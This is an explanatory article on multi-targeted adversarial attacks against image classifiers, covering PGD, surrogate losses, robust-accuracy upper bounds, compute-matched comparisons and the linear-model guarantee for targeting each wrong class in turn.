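# Multi-targeted adversarial attacks as a test of defences

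## How is an adversarial attack used to test a defence?

A multi-targeted adversarial attack tests an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "lorry". The attack starts from a picture that the classifier gets right. For each wrong class in turn, it searches for a small change that would make the classifier assign the picture to that class. If any search succeeds, the picture counts as an error. This is one of many adversarial attacks, which differ in how they search. A defence is a way of building or training a classifier so that small changes do not cause errors, and researchers use adversarial attacks mostly to find out whether a defence works.

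In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an early demonstration of adversarial attacks, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a neural network misclassify images by changing them in a way that people could hardly see. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and most attacks still work in roughly this way. Many defences followed, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) judged in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work had quickly refuted most papers proposing one. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly.

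### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A neural network that sorts images into C classes turns an image x into C raw scores, called logits, z₁ to z_C. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The letter y stands for the true class.

Without some limit the test would be trivial, since an attacker could simply replace a cat with a lorry. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. (Carlini and colleagues use the term more broadly, to take in the attacker's goals and knowledge too.) For images the most common choice is the l-infinity ball, which caps the change to each pixel value separately:

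S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attack change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. The attack may change all the pixel values at once, so the set of images within the limit, called a ball, is shaped like a box. Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1.

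An adversarial example is an image x′ in S(x) that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, which is false when ε is large enough. At ε = 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues concede that even at small ε, the l-infinity ball only crudely represents what a real adversary might do. They still defend its use, arguing that a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

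In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, and can compute with them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the classifier's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against worst-case adversaries. Defence tests are normally white-box for this reason. A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse is not true.

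### The quantity that an attack maximises

Whether the classifier is wrong is a yes-or-no matter, and this gives a search no slope to follow, because almost any tiny change to a pixel leaves the answer as it was. Attacks therefore maximise a smoother quantity in its place, a surrogate loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, the paper that introduced the multi-targeted attack under that name, write the two most common ones in terms of the logits:

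cross-entropy loss = −z_y + log( Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) )

margin loss = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, the picture shows a cat, and the logits are (2, 1, −1). The exponentials of the logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to about 10.48, and the natural logarithm of that is about 2.35, so the cross-entropy loss is about −2 + 2.35 = 0.35. The margin loss uses the highest wrong-class logit, which is the dog's, so it is −2 + 1 = −1.

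The margin loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once a wrong class scores higher than the true one. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. If the first class is the true one, logits of (1.2, 1.5, −1) give a cross-entropy of 0.90 and a wrong classification, while (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) give a higher cross-entropy of 1.03 and a correct one. An attack can therefore raise the cross-entropy a lot without producing an error.

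The two losses also weight the logits differently. At (2, 1, −1) the softmax probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A step that raises the cross-entropy lowers the cat logit with weight 0.29 and raises the dog and lorry logits with weights 0.26 and 0.04. The margin loss lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit with weight 1 each, and gives the lorry logit no weight. When the classifier gives the true class a probability very close to 1, all the cross-entropy weights shrink towards zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a computer's limited precision can then round the whole gradient to exactly zero.

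### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to raise the loss inside the permitted set is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) Each step computes

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj_S(x) [ x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ) ]

where L is the surrogate loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly while the network's weights stayed fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce it.

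The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, up or down. This suits the threat model because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving an unimportant one doesn't reduce how far an important one can move. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a linear score has n weights of average size m, a change of ε in the sign direction raises it by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96m, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. The paper's fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps because a real network is only roughly linear and its gradient changes as the image changes.

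The projection, Proj, returns the image to the permitted set after each step. For the l-infinity ball, it clips each pixel value to within a fixed distance of its original value. If that distance is 8, and a pixel value started at 100 and a step takes it to 110, the projection sets it back to 108.

The step size α and the number of steps limit how far an attack can move a pixel value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale with a limit of 8. Seven steps cover at most 14 units, too few to move a pixel value across its full 16-unit range, while twenty are more than enough. A fixed step of about a tenth of ε was popular, but Gowal and colleagues reported that the usual procedure using it was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year.

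PGD usually begins at a random point in S(x), because the loss has many local peaks and the starting point determines which one the steps climb. A restart is a fresh run on the same image, usually from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does. Their accuracy figures are a reason for some caution, though, because the starting point decided the outcome for at least some images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their defended network's accuracy fell from 93.2% against one run of 40 steps to 90.4% against twenty such runs.

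PGD also sits inside the best-known defence. Adversarial training attacks the network during its own training and teaches it the right answer on the altered images:

choose weights θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L_θ(x′, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of training images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss at the points PGD found. As late as 2020, Croce and Hein described adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

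### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if the classifier outputs t. Since t differs from the correct class y, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but an untargeted success may miss the target. For example, an attack meant to make the classifier label the cat "lorry" may produce "dog" instead, which is still an error. The tester also learns little from a failed attempt at "lorry" about whether "dog" would have worked.

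Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that targeted attacks are harder for an attacker to achieve, while resistance to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to establish. Targeted attacks can still be useful in testing, because the logical order of the two goals doesn't determine how well an actual search performs. Carlini and colleagues note that many untargeted attacks lower confidence in the right class while targeted ones raise confidence in another, and that trying each wrong class can sometimes beat a single untargeted run. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues hint at this, with 92.7% accuracy under a 40-step targeted attack and 93.2% under an untargeted attack of the same length.

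### Why the result is only an upper bound

A test reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right before the attack, and 40 of those 90 have an adversarial example within the limit. The true robust accuracy is then 50%, but the tester cannot know this. An attack that finds adversarial examples for 25 of the 40 leaves 65 images classified correctly, so the tester reports 65%. A stronger attack that finds them for 36 gives 54%. No attack can bring the figure below 50%, because it can lower the figure only by producing altered images within the limit that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone can check these by running the classifier on them.

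A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, and a bug in the attack usually does the same. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the risk measured with any particular attack is at most the true risk, and that the gap is whatever the attack fails to find. Computing the true risk exactly is infeasible for most networks. Mathematical proofs can give an upper bound on it, but in 2019 the available techniques mostly worked on networks designed with such proofs in mind.

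The bound tightens if the tester combines attacks by counting an image as broken when any of them breaks it. If a second, weaker attack breaks only 30 of the 40 vulnerable images, but these include 3 of the 4 that the stronger attack missed, the two attacks together break 39 and the bound falls from 54% to 51%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method over reporting a separate accuracy for each attack.

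A weak attack can overstate a defence's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The defended network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, got 87.3% of unaltered test images right. At a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The choice of loss also affects the measured accuracy. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 models, and with the setting that most often did best, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues had found the two losses about equally good on most models, so the difference probably comes in large part from models on which cross-entropy does badly.

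At some point, running an attack for more steps adds little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results with 40 steps instead of the default 100, on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were only about 0.5% above those on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Faulty software can distort results far more than using fewer steps does. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how closely each approached the best result from any attack in their collection. One variant of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

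*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. The safest reading of a robust accuracy figure is therefore as a property of the classifier and the attack together. This is one reason to agree on a common test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, as the current standard tool of RobustBench.

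In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and found that every one was substantially less accurate under attack than claimed, even though almost all had already been tested with attacks tailored to them. A recurring cause of such overestimates in this literature is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its errors remain. PGD then stalls or climbs in the wrong direction, and the tester records a high robust accuracy for a classifier that another kind of search would break. This happened with seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied.

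## What does a multi-targeted attack do that standard PGD does not?

When standard PGD fails on an image, the usual next step is a restart, which changes only the starting point. A multi-targeted attack also changes the loss, so that each run pushes the image towards a different wrong class. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind published the attack in October 2019 under the name MultiTargeted.

### The algorithm

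For a chosen wrong class t, the loss is the target's logit minus the true class's logit:

L_t = z_t − z_y

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit. In the earlier example of a cat with logits of (2, 1, −1) for cat, dog and lorry, PGD on this loss starts by pushing towards dog, and it switches to lorry only if the lorry logit happens to overtake the dog logit during the attack. A multi-targeted attack runs once for dog and once for lorry, and keeps the same target throughout each run. In the lorry run, the loss gives weight 1 each to raising the lorry logit and lowering the cat logit, and no weight to the dog logit. These weights don't shrink when the classifier is very confident, as the weights in cross-entropy do.

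In pseudocode, with K steps per run and N restarts per target, the attack on one image is:

```
repeat N times:
    for each wrong class t in the target list:
        x′ ← a random point in S(x)
        reset the optimiser
        for k = 1 to K:
            g  ← gradient of (z_t − z_y) at x′
            x′ ← Proj_S(x) [ x′ + α_k · Opt(g) ]
            if the classifier gets x′ wrong:
                stop and return x′
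report that the attack found no error
```

Opt is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. In the version of PGD described earlier, it is the sign function. Removing the loop over classes and replacing z_t − z_y with the margin loss gives standard PGD with restarts.

The attack checks for an error after every step, so a run succeeds even if it reaches a misclassified point and then moves away from it. The order of the loops also matters slightly. Every class gets its first run before any class gets a second, so the attack tends to succeed early on an image that is very easily pushed into one wrong class.

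### Any wrong class counts

Although each run has a target, the attack as a whole is untargeted, so any misclassification counts as a success. Suppose the lorry run moves the cat picture's logits to (0.5, 0.8, 0.2). The lorry logit is still below the cat logit, so L_t is −0.3, but the attack has succeeded because the classifier now outputs "dog". At (0.5, 0.9, 0.7) the lorry logit is above the cat logit and L_t is +0.2, yet the output is still "dog". A positive L_t always means an error, because at least one wrong class scores higher than the true one, but the classifier outputs the target only if the target scores higher than every other class.

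Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the same difference of logits in two attacks with different definitions of success. Their Multi-Targeted attack targets the classes in turn and succeeds if any run makes the classifier err. Their Random-Targeted attack picks one wrong class at random and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that class. They tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. An untargeted attack cut the network's accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%, while the Random-Targeted attack reached its chosen class on 0.5% of images. A tester who looked only at the 0.5% might have wrongly concluded that the network was robust.

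Splitting the search by class adds nothing to the set of errors that exist. The order in which one takes two maxima makes no difference, so

max over x′ in S(x) of [ max over t ≠ y of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t ≠ y of [ max over x′ in S(x) of (z_t − z_y) ]

PGD on the margin loss searches for the value on the left, and a multi-targeted attack searches for the value on the right. If every run found the maximum over the permitted set, the two attacks would break exactly the same images. Any advantage of the multi-targeted attack must therefore come from runs that stop short of the maximum. Gowal and colleagues prove that for a linear model, one run per wrong class is enough to find the optimum, a guarantee the margin loss lacks.

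### Which classes to target

On a dataset with ten classes, the attack can afford to target all nine wrong ones. For larger numbers of classes, Gowal and colleagues allow a shorter list, the top-T targets:

targets = { t ≠ y : fewer than T wrong classes have a higher logit than t }

Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog, 2.4 for deer, −0.5 for lorry and −1.2 for ship. With T = 2, the attack targets the two wrong classes with the highest logits, dog and deer, and leaves out lorry and ship.

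Croce and Hein later built the same rule into the targeted attacks of AutoAttack, which target the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 in ImageNet. The ranking takes almost no extra compute, since one forward pass gives all the logits. But it is only a guess about which classes a small change can reach, so the attack may fail on an image whose only reachable wrong class ranks below the top nine.

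### The settings

Gowal and colleagues replace the sign function with Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each pixel value's step by the recent size of its gradients. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the step size each time, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less. They found Adam the most consistent choice and the least sensitive to the step size, although the sign function did better on some networks, such as those with sigmoid units, whose output flattens at both ends.

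The step size starts at 0.1, drops to 0.01 after half the steps and to 0.001 after three quarters. At ε = 8/255, the permitted range for a pixel value is about 0.063 wide on the 0-to-1 scale. If the step size is on the same scale, one step of 0.1 can move a pixel value from one end of its range to the other, and the projection cuts off the excess. Crossing the range takes about seven steps at 0.01 and 63 at 0.001. The first half of a run can therefore jump between distant parts of the permitted region, and the second half makes finer adjustments.

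This schedule isn't part of the attack's definition. Qin and colleagues kept the step size at 0.1 for all 200 steps of their Multi-Targeted runs, and reduced it in stages only for their other attacks. Gowal and colleagues used one schedule for every multi-targeted test because they had found the attack fairly insensitive to such choices. For ordinary PGD, they searched over optimisers, losses and step sizes, including the same schedule, and reported the best variant. Any bias this introduced into their comparison would favour PGD. They still advise testers to retune any PGD attack for each model.

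### Counting the cost

With nine targets and the same number of restarts for each, a multi-targeted attack makes nine times as many runs as ordinary PGD. It could find more errors simply because it searches for longer. A fair comparison therefore gives both attacks the same budget, measured in gradient evaluations:

gradient evaluations per image = steps × restarts per target × targets

An attack with 1,000 steps, 20 restarts per target and 9 targets uses 1,000 × 20 × 9 = 180,000 evaluations. Ordinary PGD has only one loss, so it gets 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each, which also makes 180,000. Gowal and colleagues matched their attacks in this way throughout:

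| Multi-targeted attack (steps × restarts × targets) | Ordinary PGD (steps × restarts) | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 20 × 2 | 200 × 40 | 8,000 |
| 200 × 20 × 9 | 200 × 180 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 × 20 × 9 | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 |
| 1,000 × 200 × 9 | 1,000 × 1,800 | 1,800,000 |

The notation is easy to misread because it leaves out the third number when the attack targets every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, "MT" with a superscript of 1000×20 therefore means 180,000 evaluations, not 20,000.

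These numbers are maximums, because both attacks can stop at the first error. At the 180,000 setting, an image that breaks in its first run needs at most 1,000 evaluations, while an image that never breaks needs all 180,000. If 44% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images survive, those 4,400 images need 792 million evaluations. Most of the computing time in a long test of a good defence therefore goes to images that the attack fails to break.

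With the same total number of runs, a multi-targeted attack uses more losses than PGD but tries fewer starting points for each. In the example above, each of its nine losses gets 20 random starts, while PGD's single loss gets 180. This puts the multi-targeted attack at a disadvantage on a classifier where the starting point matters more than the target, as Gowal and colleagues found with a network trained on MNIST. A tester limited to five runs per image can't try all nine classes and has to shorten the target list.

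Some published comparisons give the multi-targeted attack more computation than untargeted PGD. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) ran the multi-targeted attack with 200 steps and 20 restarts for each target class, but ran untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts in total. On CIFAR-10, that is 36,000 evaluations against 4,000. Their strongest network kept an accuracy of 56.3% under the multi-targeted attack and 61.1% under untargeted PGD. These two figures alone don't rule out the extra computation as the cause of the gap, but more restarts of the same loss would probably not have closed it, because untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts (100,000 evaluations) was slightly weaker than the version with 4,000. Croce and Hein's comparison is also unequal, though less so, with nine target classes against five untargeted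 restarts.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were attacking every wrong class well before 2019. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) chose the target class in three ways. For the "average case", they picked a wrong class at random. For the "best case" and "worst case", they attacked every wrong class and reported the one that was easiest or hardest to reach, respectively. The best case is close to a multi-targeted attack, but they sought the smallest change that produced a given class, whereas Gowal and colleagues fix the size of the change in advance and accept any error. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner saved time by drawing 100 target classes at random, whereas the top-T rule would take the highest-scoring ones.

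By February 2019, Carlini and colleagues were advising testers to try both targeted and untargeted attacks. The name MultiTargeted appeared that May in the paper on labels by Uesato and colleagues, five months before Gowal and colleagues published their paper in October. Qin and colleagues used the hyphenated form in July. These earlier uses don't point to a rival inventor, because the papers share authors. Uesato, Po-Sen Huang and Pushmeet Kohli co-wrote both the paper on labels and the October paper, and Gowal and Kohli co-wrote Qin's. A revised version of the paper on labels also credits the attack to Gowal and colleagues and thanks Gowal for help in running it. Researchers at DeepMind most likely used the attack on their own defences for some months before they published a full account of it.

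The two earlier papers also differ in small ways from the algorithm above. Uesato and colleagues return the altered image with the highest margin loss, whereas the pseudocode stops at the first error. Both rules give the same robust accuracy if they examine the same points, because the margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. However, they can return different images, and stopping early takes less compute.

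### Similar names for other methods

Gowal and colleagues abbreviate their attack to MT. MMA, which could be mistaken for a multi-targeted attack, usually stands for Max-Margin Adversarial training in work on adversarial examples. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed this defence in *MMA Training*, so "MMA" in a table of results normally labels a network under attack. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same limit ε for every training image. Max-Margin Adversarial training instead estimates, for each image, the smallest change that causes an error. It then adjusts the network's weights at that point so that the smallest harmful change becomes larger, up to a cap. The "margin" is the distance between an image and the nearest error, not the gap between logits in the margin loss.

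"Multi-target" also describes a different kind of attack. In *Once a MAN* (2019), Han, Dong and colleagues trained a neural network to produce adversarial examples. The network takes a picture and the label of any wrong class, and returns an altered picture meant to make the classifier output that class. Earlier networks of this kind could aim at only one class, so an attacker who wanted a choice of 1,000 classes had to train 1,000 networks. Han and colleagues' network handles all the classes after a single round of training, so they called it a Multi-target Adversarial Network. It then produces each example in one forward pass without further access to the classifier, whereas the attack of Gowal and colleagues computes gradients through the classifier for every image.

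*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) continues this line of work with the Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), which takes an image of the target class instead of a label. This lets the attacker target classes the generator was not trained on, in classifiers whose weights and training data are unknown. Gonçalves and colleagues trained their generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800 and on seven other datasets, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

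They measure success as the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the designated class, averaged over the classes. On CIFAR-10, this rate ranged from about 9% to 13%, depending on the network used to train the generator. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give robust accuracy, because it leaves out images that the classifier assigns to another wrong class.

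## Why can aiming at one class at a time find errors that standard PGD misses?

PGD on the margin loss pushes the picture towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but there may be no permitted change that makes the model choose that class. PGD can then raise the loss as much as the limit allows and leave the picture correctly classified, without ever having pushed towards another class that was within reach. A multi-targeted attack avoids this because each run aims at a single class from start to finish.

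### An example with a single number

Suppose the image is a single number, which the attacker may change by any amount d between −1 and 1. The true class is 0, and the gaps between the two wrong classes and the true one are

z₁ − z₀ = −0.5 + 0.4d

z₂ − z₀ = −0.5 − 0.8d

The classifier makes an error when either gap is positive. The gap for class 1 is at most −0.1, at d = 1, so no attack can make the classifier predict class 1. The gap for class 2 is positive when d is below −0.625, and it reaches 0.3 at d = −1.

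The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at d = 0. When d is positive, class 1 has the larger gap, so PGD raises d until it stops at d = 1, where the loss is −0.1 and the classifier is still right. When d is negative, class 2 has the larger gap, so PGD lowers d to −1 and finds an error. A random start is equally likely to fall on either side, so one run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Longer runs don't help, because every step moves d away from 0, so a run that starts on the wrong side never crosses over.

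In a multi-targeted attack, the run for class 1 usually fails, but the run for class 2 reaches d = −1 from any starting point because the gap for class 2 has the same slope everywhere. The attack therefore always succeeds.

PGD can do much worse than this. Take the gaps

z₁ − z₀ = −0.3 + 0.2d

z₂ − z₀ = −2.86 − 3d

Class 1 again gets no higher than −0.1. Class 2 is far behind at d = 0, but its gap changes quickly and reaches 0.14 at d = −1. It leads only where d is below −0.8, which is a tenth of the interval. PGD therefore succeeds 10% of the time with one random start and 19% with two, and would need 22 starts for a 90% chance of success. The two targeted runs still always succeed. The numbers in both examples are illustrative and follow the pattern of two diagrams by Gowal and colleagues, in which PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% and 25% of the time.

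In the second example, class 1 starts with a higher logit than class 2 but is harder to reach. Closing the gap for class 1 would take a change of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, which is over the limit, while class 2 needs only 2.86 / 3 ≈ 0.95. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove the general rule for linear models. The nearest wrong class in Euclidean distance is the one with the smallest ratio of the logit gap to the length of the gap's gradient.

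Cross-entropy has the same weakness, but it is milder in these examples. Cross-entropy gives some weight to every wrong class, which moves its lowest point to about d = 0.58 in the first example and d = 0.05 in the second. PGD on cross-entropy therefore succeeds from about 79% and 52% of starting points, compared with 50% and 10% for the margin loss. But the cross-entropy success rates depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change any classification, but it makes the leading wrong class dominate the cross-entropy, which lowers the success rates to about 53% and 14%.

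### Random linear classifiers

Gowal and colleagues simulated random linear classifiers with a one-dimensional input to see how often this happens without hand-picked numbers. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the input to zero and allowed changes of up to 1 in either direction. They treated the class with the highest logit at zero as the true class, and called an input "attackable" if some permitted change would make the classifier choose another class.

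Across a million repetitions with three classes and two restarts, PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the attackable inputs, while the multi-targeted attack succeeded on all of them. PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. These figures imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable class.

Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern with more classes, giving PGD one restart fewer than the number of classes. PGD failed more often when fewer wrong classes were reachable. This is a drawback in a test of defences, because a good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach. We can infer little from the percentages about trained networks, whose weights are not random and whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

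### The guarantee for linear models

The multi-targeted attack's perfect score in the simulation follows from a theorem. Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the image, and that the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose also that the attack makes at least one run for each of the C − 1 wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues prove that the multi-targeted attack then finds a point with the highest margin loss in the permitted set. It therefore finds an error whenever one exists. The proof has four steps:

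1. The difference between two linear functions is linear, so each gap z_t − z_y is a linear function of the image.
2. A linear function has no false peaks on a convex set. If some point b has a larger gap than point a, the straight line from a to b lies inside the set and the gap rises steadily along it. An attack at a can therefore still climb.
3. Each run thus ends at the largest gap that its target class can attain.
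4. The largest of these C − 1 gaps is the highest margin loss in the set, because the order in which one takes the two maxima makes no difference.

The second step fails for PGD on the margin loss. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. The V in the first example is the simplest case. A search that climbs such a function can end at any of several separate peaks on the edge of the permitted set. In a linear model, each peak is the best point for the wrong class that scores highest there. PGD therefore fails only when it ends at the best point for an unreachable class, which explains why it never failed in the simulation when both wrong classes were reachable.

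Gowal and colleagues say the theorem shows that the multi-targeted attack is "stronger" than PGD on either loss. "At least as strong" would be more exact, since PGD sometimes finds every error too. They add that the same reasoning applies to gaps that curve, provided they are strictly monotonic, meaning they always rise or always fall.

For a linear model and the l-infinity ball, one step of the fast gradient sign method for each wrong class would find the largest gaps, so hardly any search is needed. The theorem is of interest mainly because a second version requires the model to be linear only within the permitted set around one image. A network could meet this condition and still be strongly curved over larger distances.

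### Does the guarantee carry over to a real test?

The theorem requires a run for every wrong class, so it doesn't apply when a tester shortens the target list. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack failed to make the model misclassify. They succeeded with both by aiming at classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside the nine that AutoAttack targets.

Each run must also reach its peak. In the first example, with steps of 0.1, a run for class 2 that starts at d = 1 reaches d = −0.6 after 16 steps without finding an error, but finds one on the next step.

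The step rule also has to suit the permitted set. Croce and Hein write PGD in a general form that adds the gradient itself instead of its sign. On a linear loss, this version approaches the best point of any bounded convex set, while sign steps do so for a box but not for a round set. If the loss is x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the permitted set is a disc of radius 1, sign steps change both coordinates by the same amount and end near (0.71, 0.71), where the loss is about 0.78. The best point on the disc gives about 1.00. Adam behaves like the sign function when the gradient is constant, so it would have the same problem on the disc. Neither has this problem on the l-infinity ball, which is a box.

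The condition of linearity is much harder to meet. Qin and colleagues measure how far a network departs from it with a quantity γ(ε, x), the largest difference within the limit between the true loss ℓ and a straight-line prediction from the original image. For every permitted change δ,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

If γ is zero, the gradient at the original image is enough to bound how much any attack can raise the loss. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image for two adversarially trained networks. The loss was highly non-linear in the network trained with one step of PGD and much smoother in the one trained with eight. Their multi-targeted attack still reduced the one-step network's accuracy to 0%. Although linearity is sufficient for the attack to succeed, this result shows that it isn't necessary.

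Melamed and colleagues tested more recent defended networks, from 2023, by measuring how much the gradient changes between an image x₀ and a nearby point x₀ + v:

α = ‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

N is the network's output, and the double bars denote length. A linear model has α = 0 everywhere. On one ImageNet network and one CIFAR-100 network, α stayed very small in random directions. It was larger in the gradient direction, the one that matters to an attack, because small changes added up along that direction. Straight-line predictions of the logits still stayed close to the true values in the plotted examples.

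Melamed and colleagues also found that the logits looked less linear for one of the photographs that AutoAttack had failed to break. They conjecture that this is because an adversarial example for that image is difficult to find. If the network is generally less linear around hard images, an average over all test images overstates the theorem's relevance, because any decent attack breaks the easy images and a comparison between two strong attacks depends on the hard ones.

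### When a fixed target does worse

For nonlinear models, Gowal and colleagues consider Z(x), the set of all logits that the permitted images can produce. The gaps are linear functions of the logits, so they argue that the multi-targeted attack should still do well if Z(x) is convex. Convexity isn't quite enough, because PGD moves through images rather than logits. Suppose there is only one wrong class, and its gap rises and falls several times as d changes. The possible gaps still form an interval, which is convex, but PGD can stop at any of the peaks, not just the highest.

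If Z(x) isn't convex, fixing the target can make the attack worse. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, and a permitted set that isn't convex. In one drawing, more starting points lead to the best attack under the margin loss than under the multi-targeted attack. Shifting the original input slightly reverses the result, so neither attack is better in general.

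A one-dimensional example, again with made-up numbers, shows how this can happen even when the permitted set is an ordinary interval. Let d run from −1 to 1 and let the gaps be

z₁ − z₀ = −0.3 − 0.2|d|

z₂ − z₀ = −0.2 + d if d ≥ −0.5, and −0.8 − 0.2d if d < −0.5

Class 1 is never reachable, and its gap has a low peak at d = 0. Class 2 is reachable for d above 0.2, but its gap dips at d = −0.5 and rises slightly towards d = −1.

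In this case, a single run of PGD on the margin loss succeeds from every starting point, because following the leading class carries it across the dip that can stop a run targeting class 2. At the left end class 1 leads, and its gap rises to the right. At d = −0.125 class 2 takes the lead, and its gap also rises to the right, all the way to d = 1. A run that targets class 2 follows only that class's gap, so if it starts to the left of the dip, as a quarter of random starts do, it moves left to d = −1 and fails. A run that targets class 1 moves towards d = 0 and succeeds only if it starts among the 40% of points that the classifier already gets wrong. With one run for each class, the multi-targeted attack therefore fails 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of the time.

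### Measuring linearity with singular values

Gowal and colleagues expected their attack to do best on networks that are close to linear within the permitted set. To measure this closeness, they picked a hundred random permitted points around each of ten test images and computed the gradient of every logit at each point. They then stacked each logit's gradients into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the gradients spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

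In a linear model, a logit has the same gradient everywhere, so a matrix of its gradients at different points has only one nonzero singular value. For example, two gradients that both equal (3, 4) give singular values of about 7.07 and 0, which become 1 and 0 when divided by the largest. The perpendicular gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 5 and 5, which become 1 and 1. A steep drop after the first value therefore suggests that the network is nearly linear.

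The measure can miss some kinds of curvature. Gowal and colleagues write that a model with only one non-zero singular value is linear, but the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) also give singular values of 7.07 and 0. A logit with these gradients rises in one place and falls in another along the same direction, and this kind of curvature produces false peaks.

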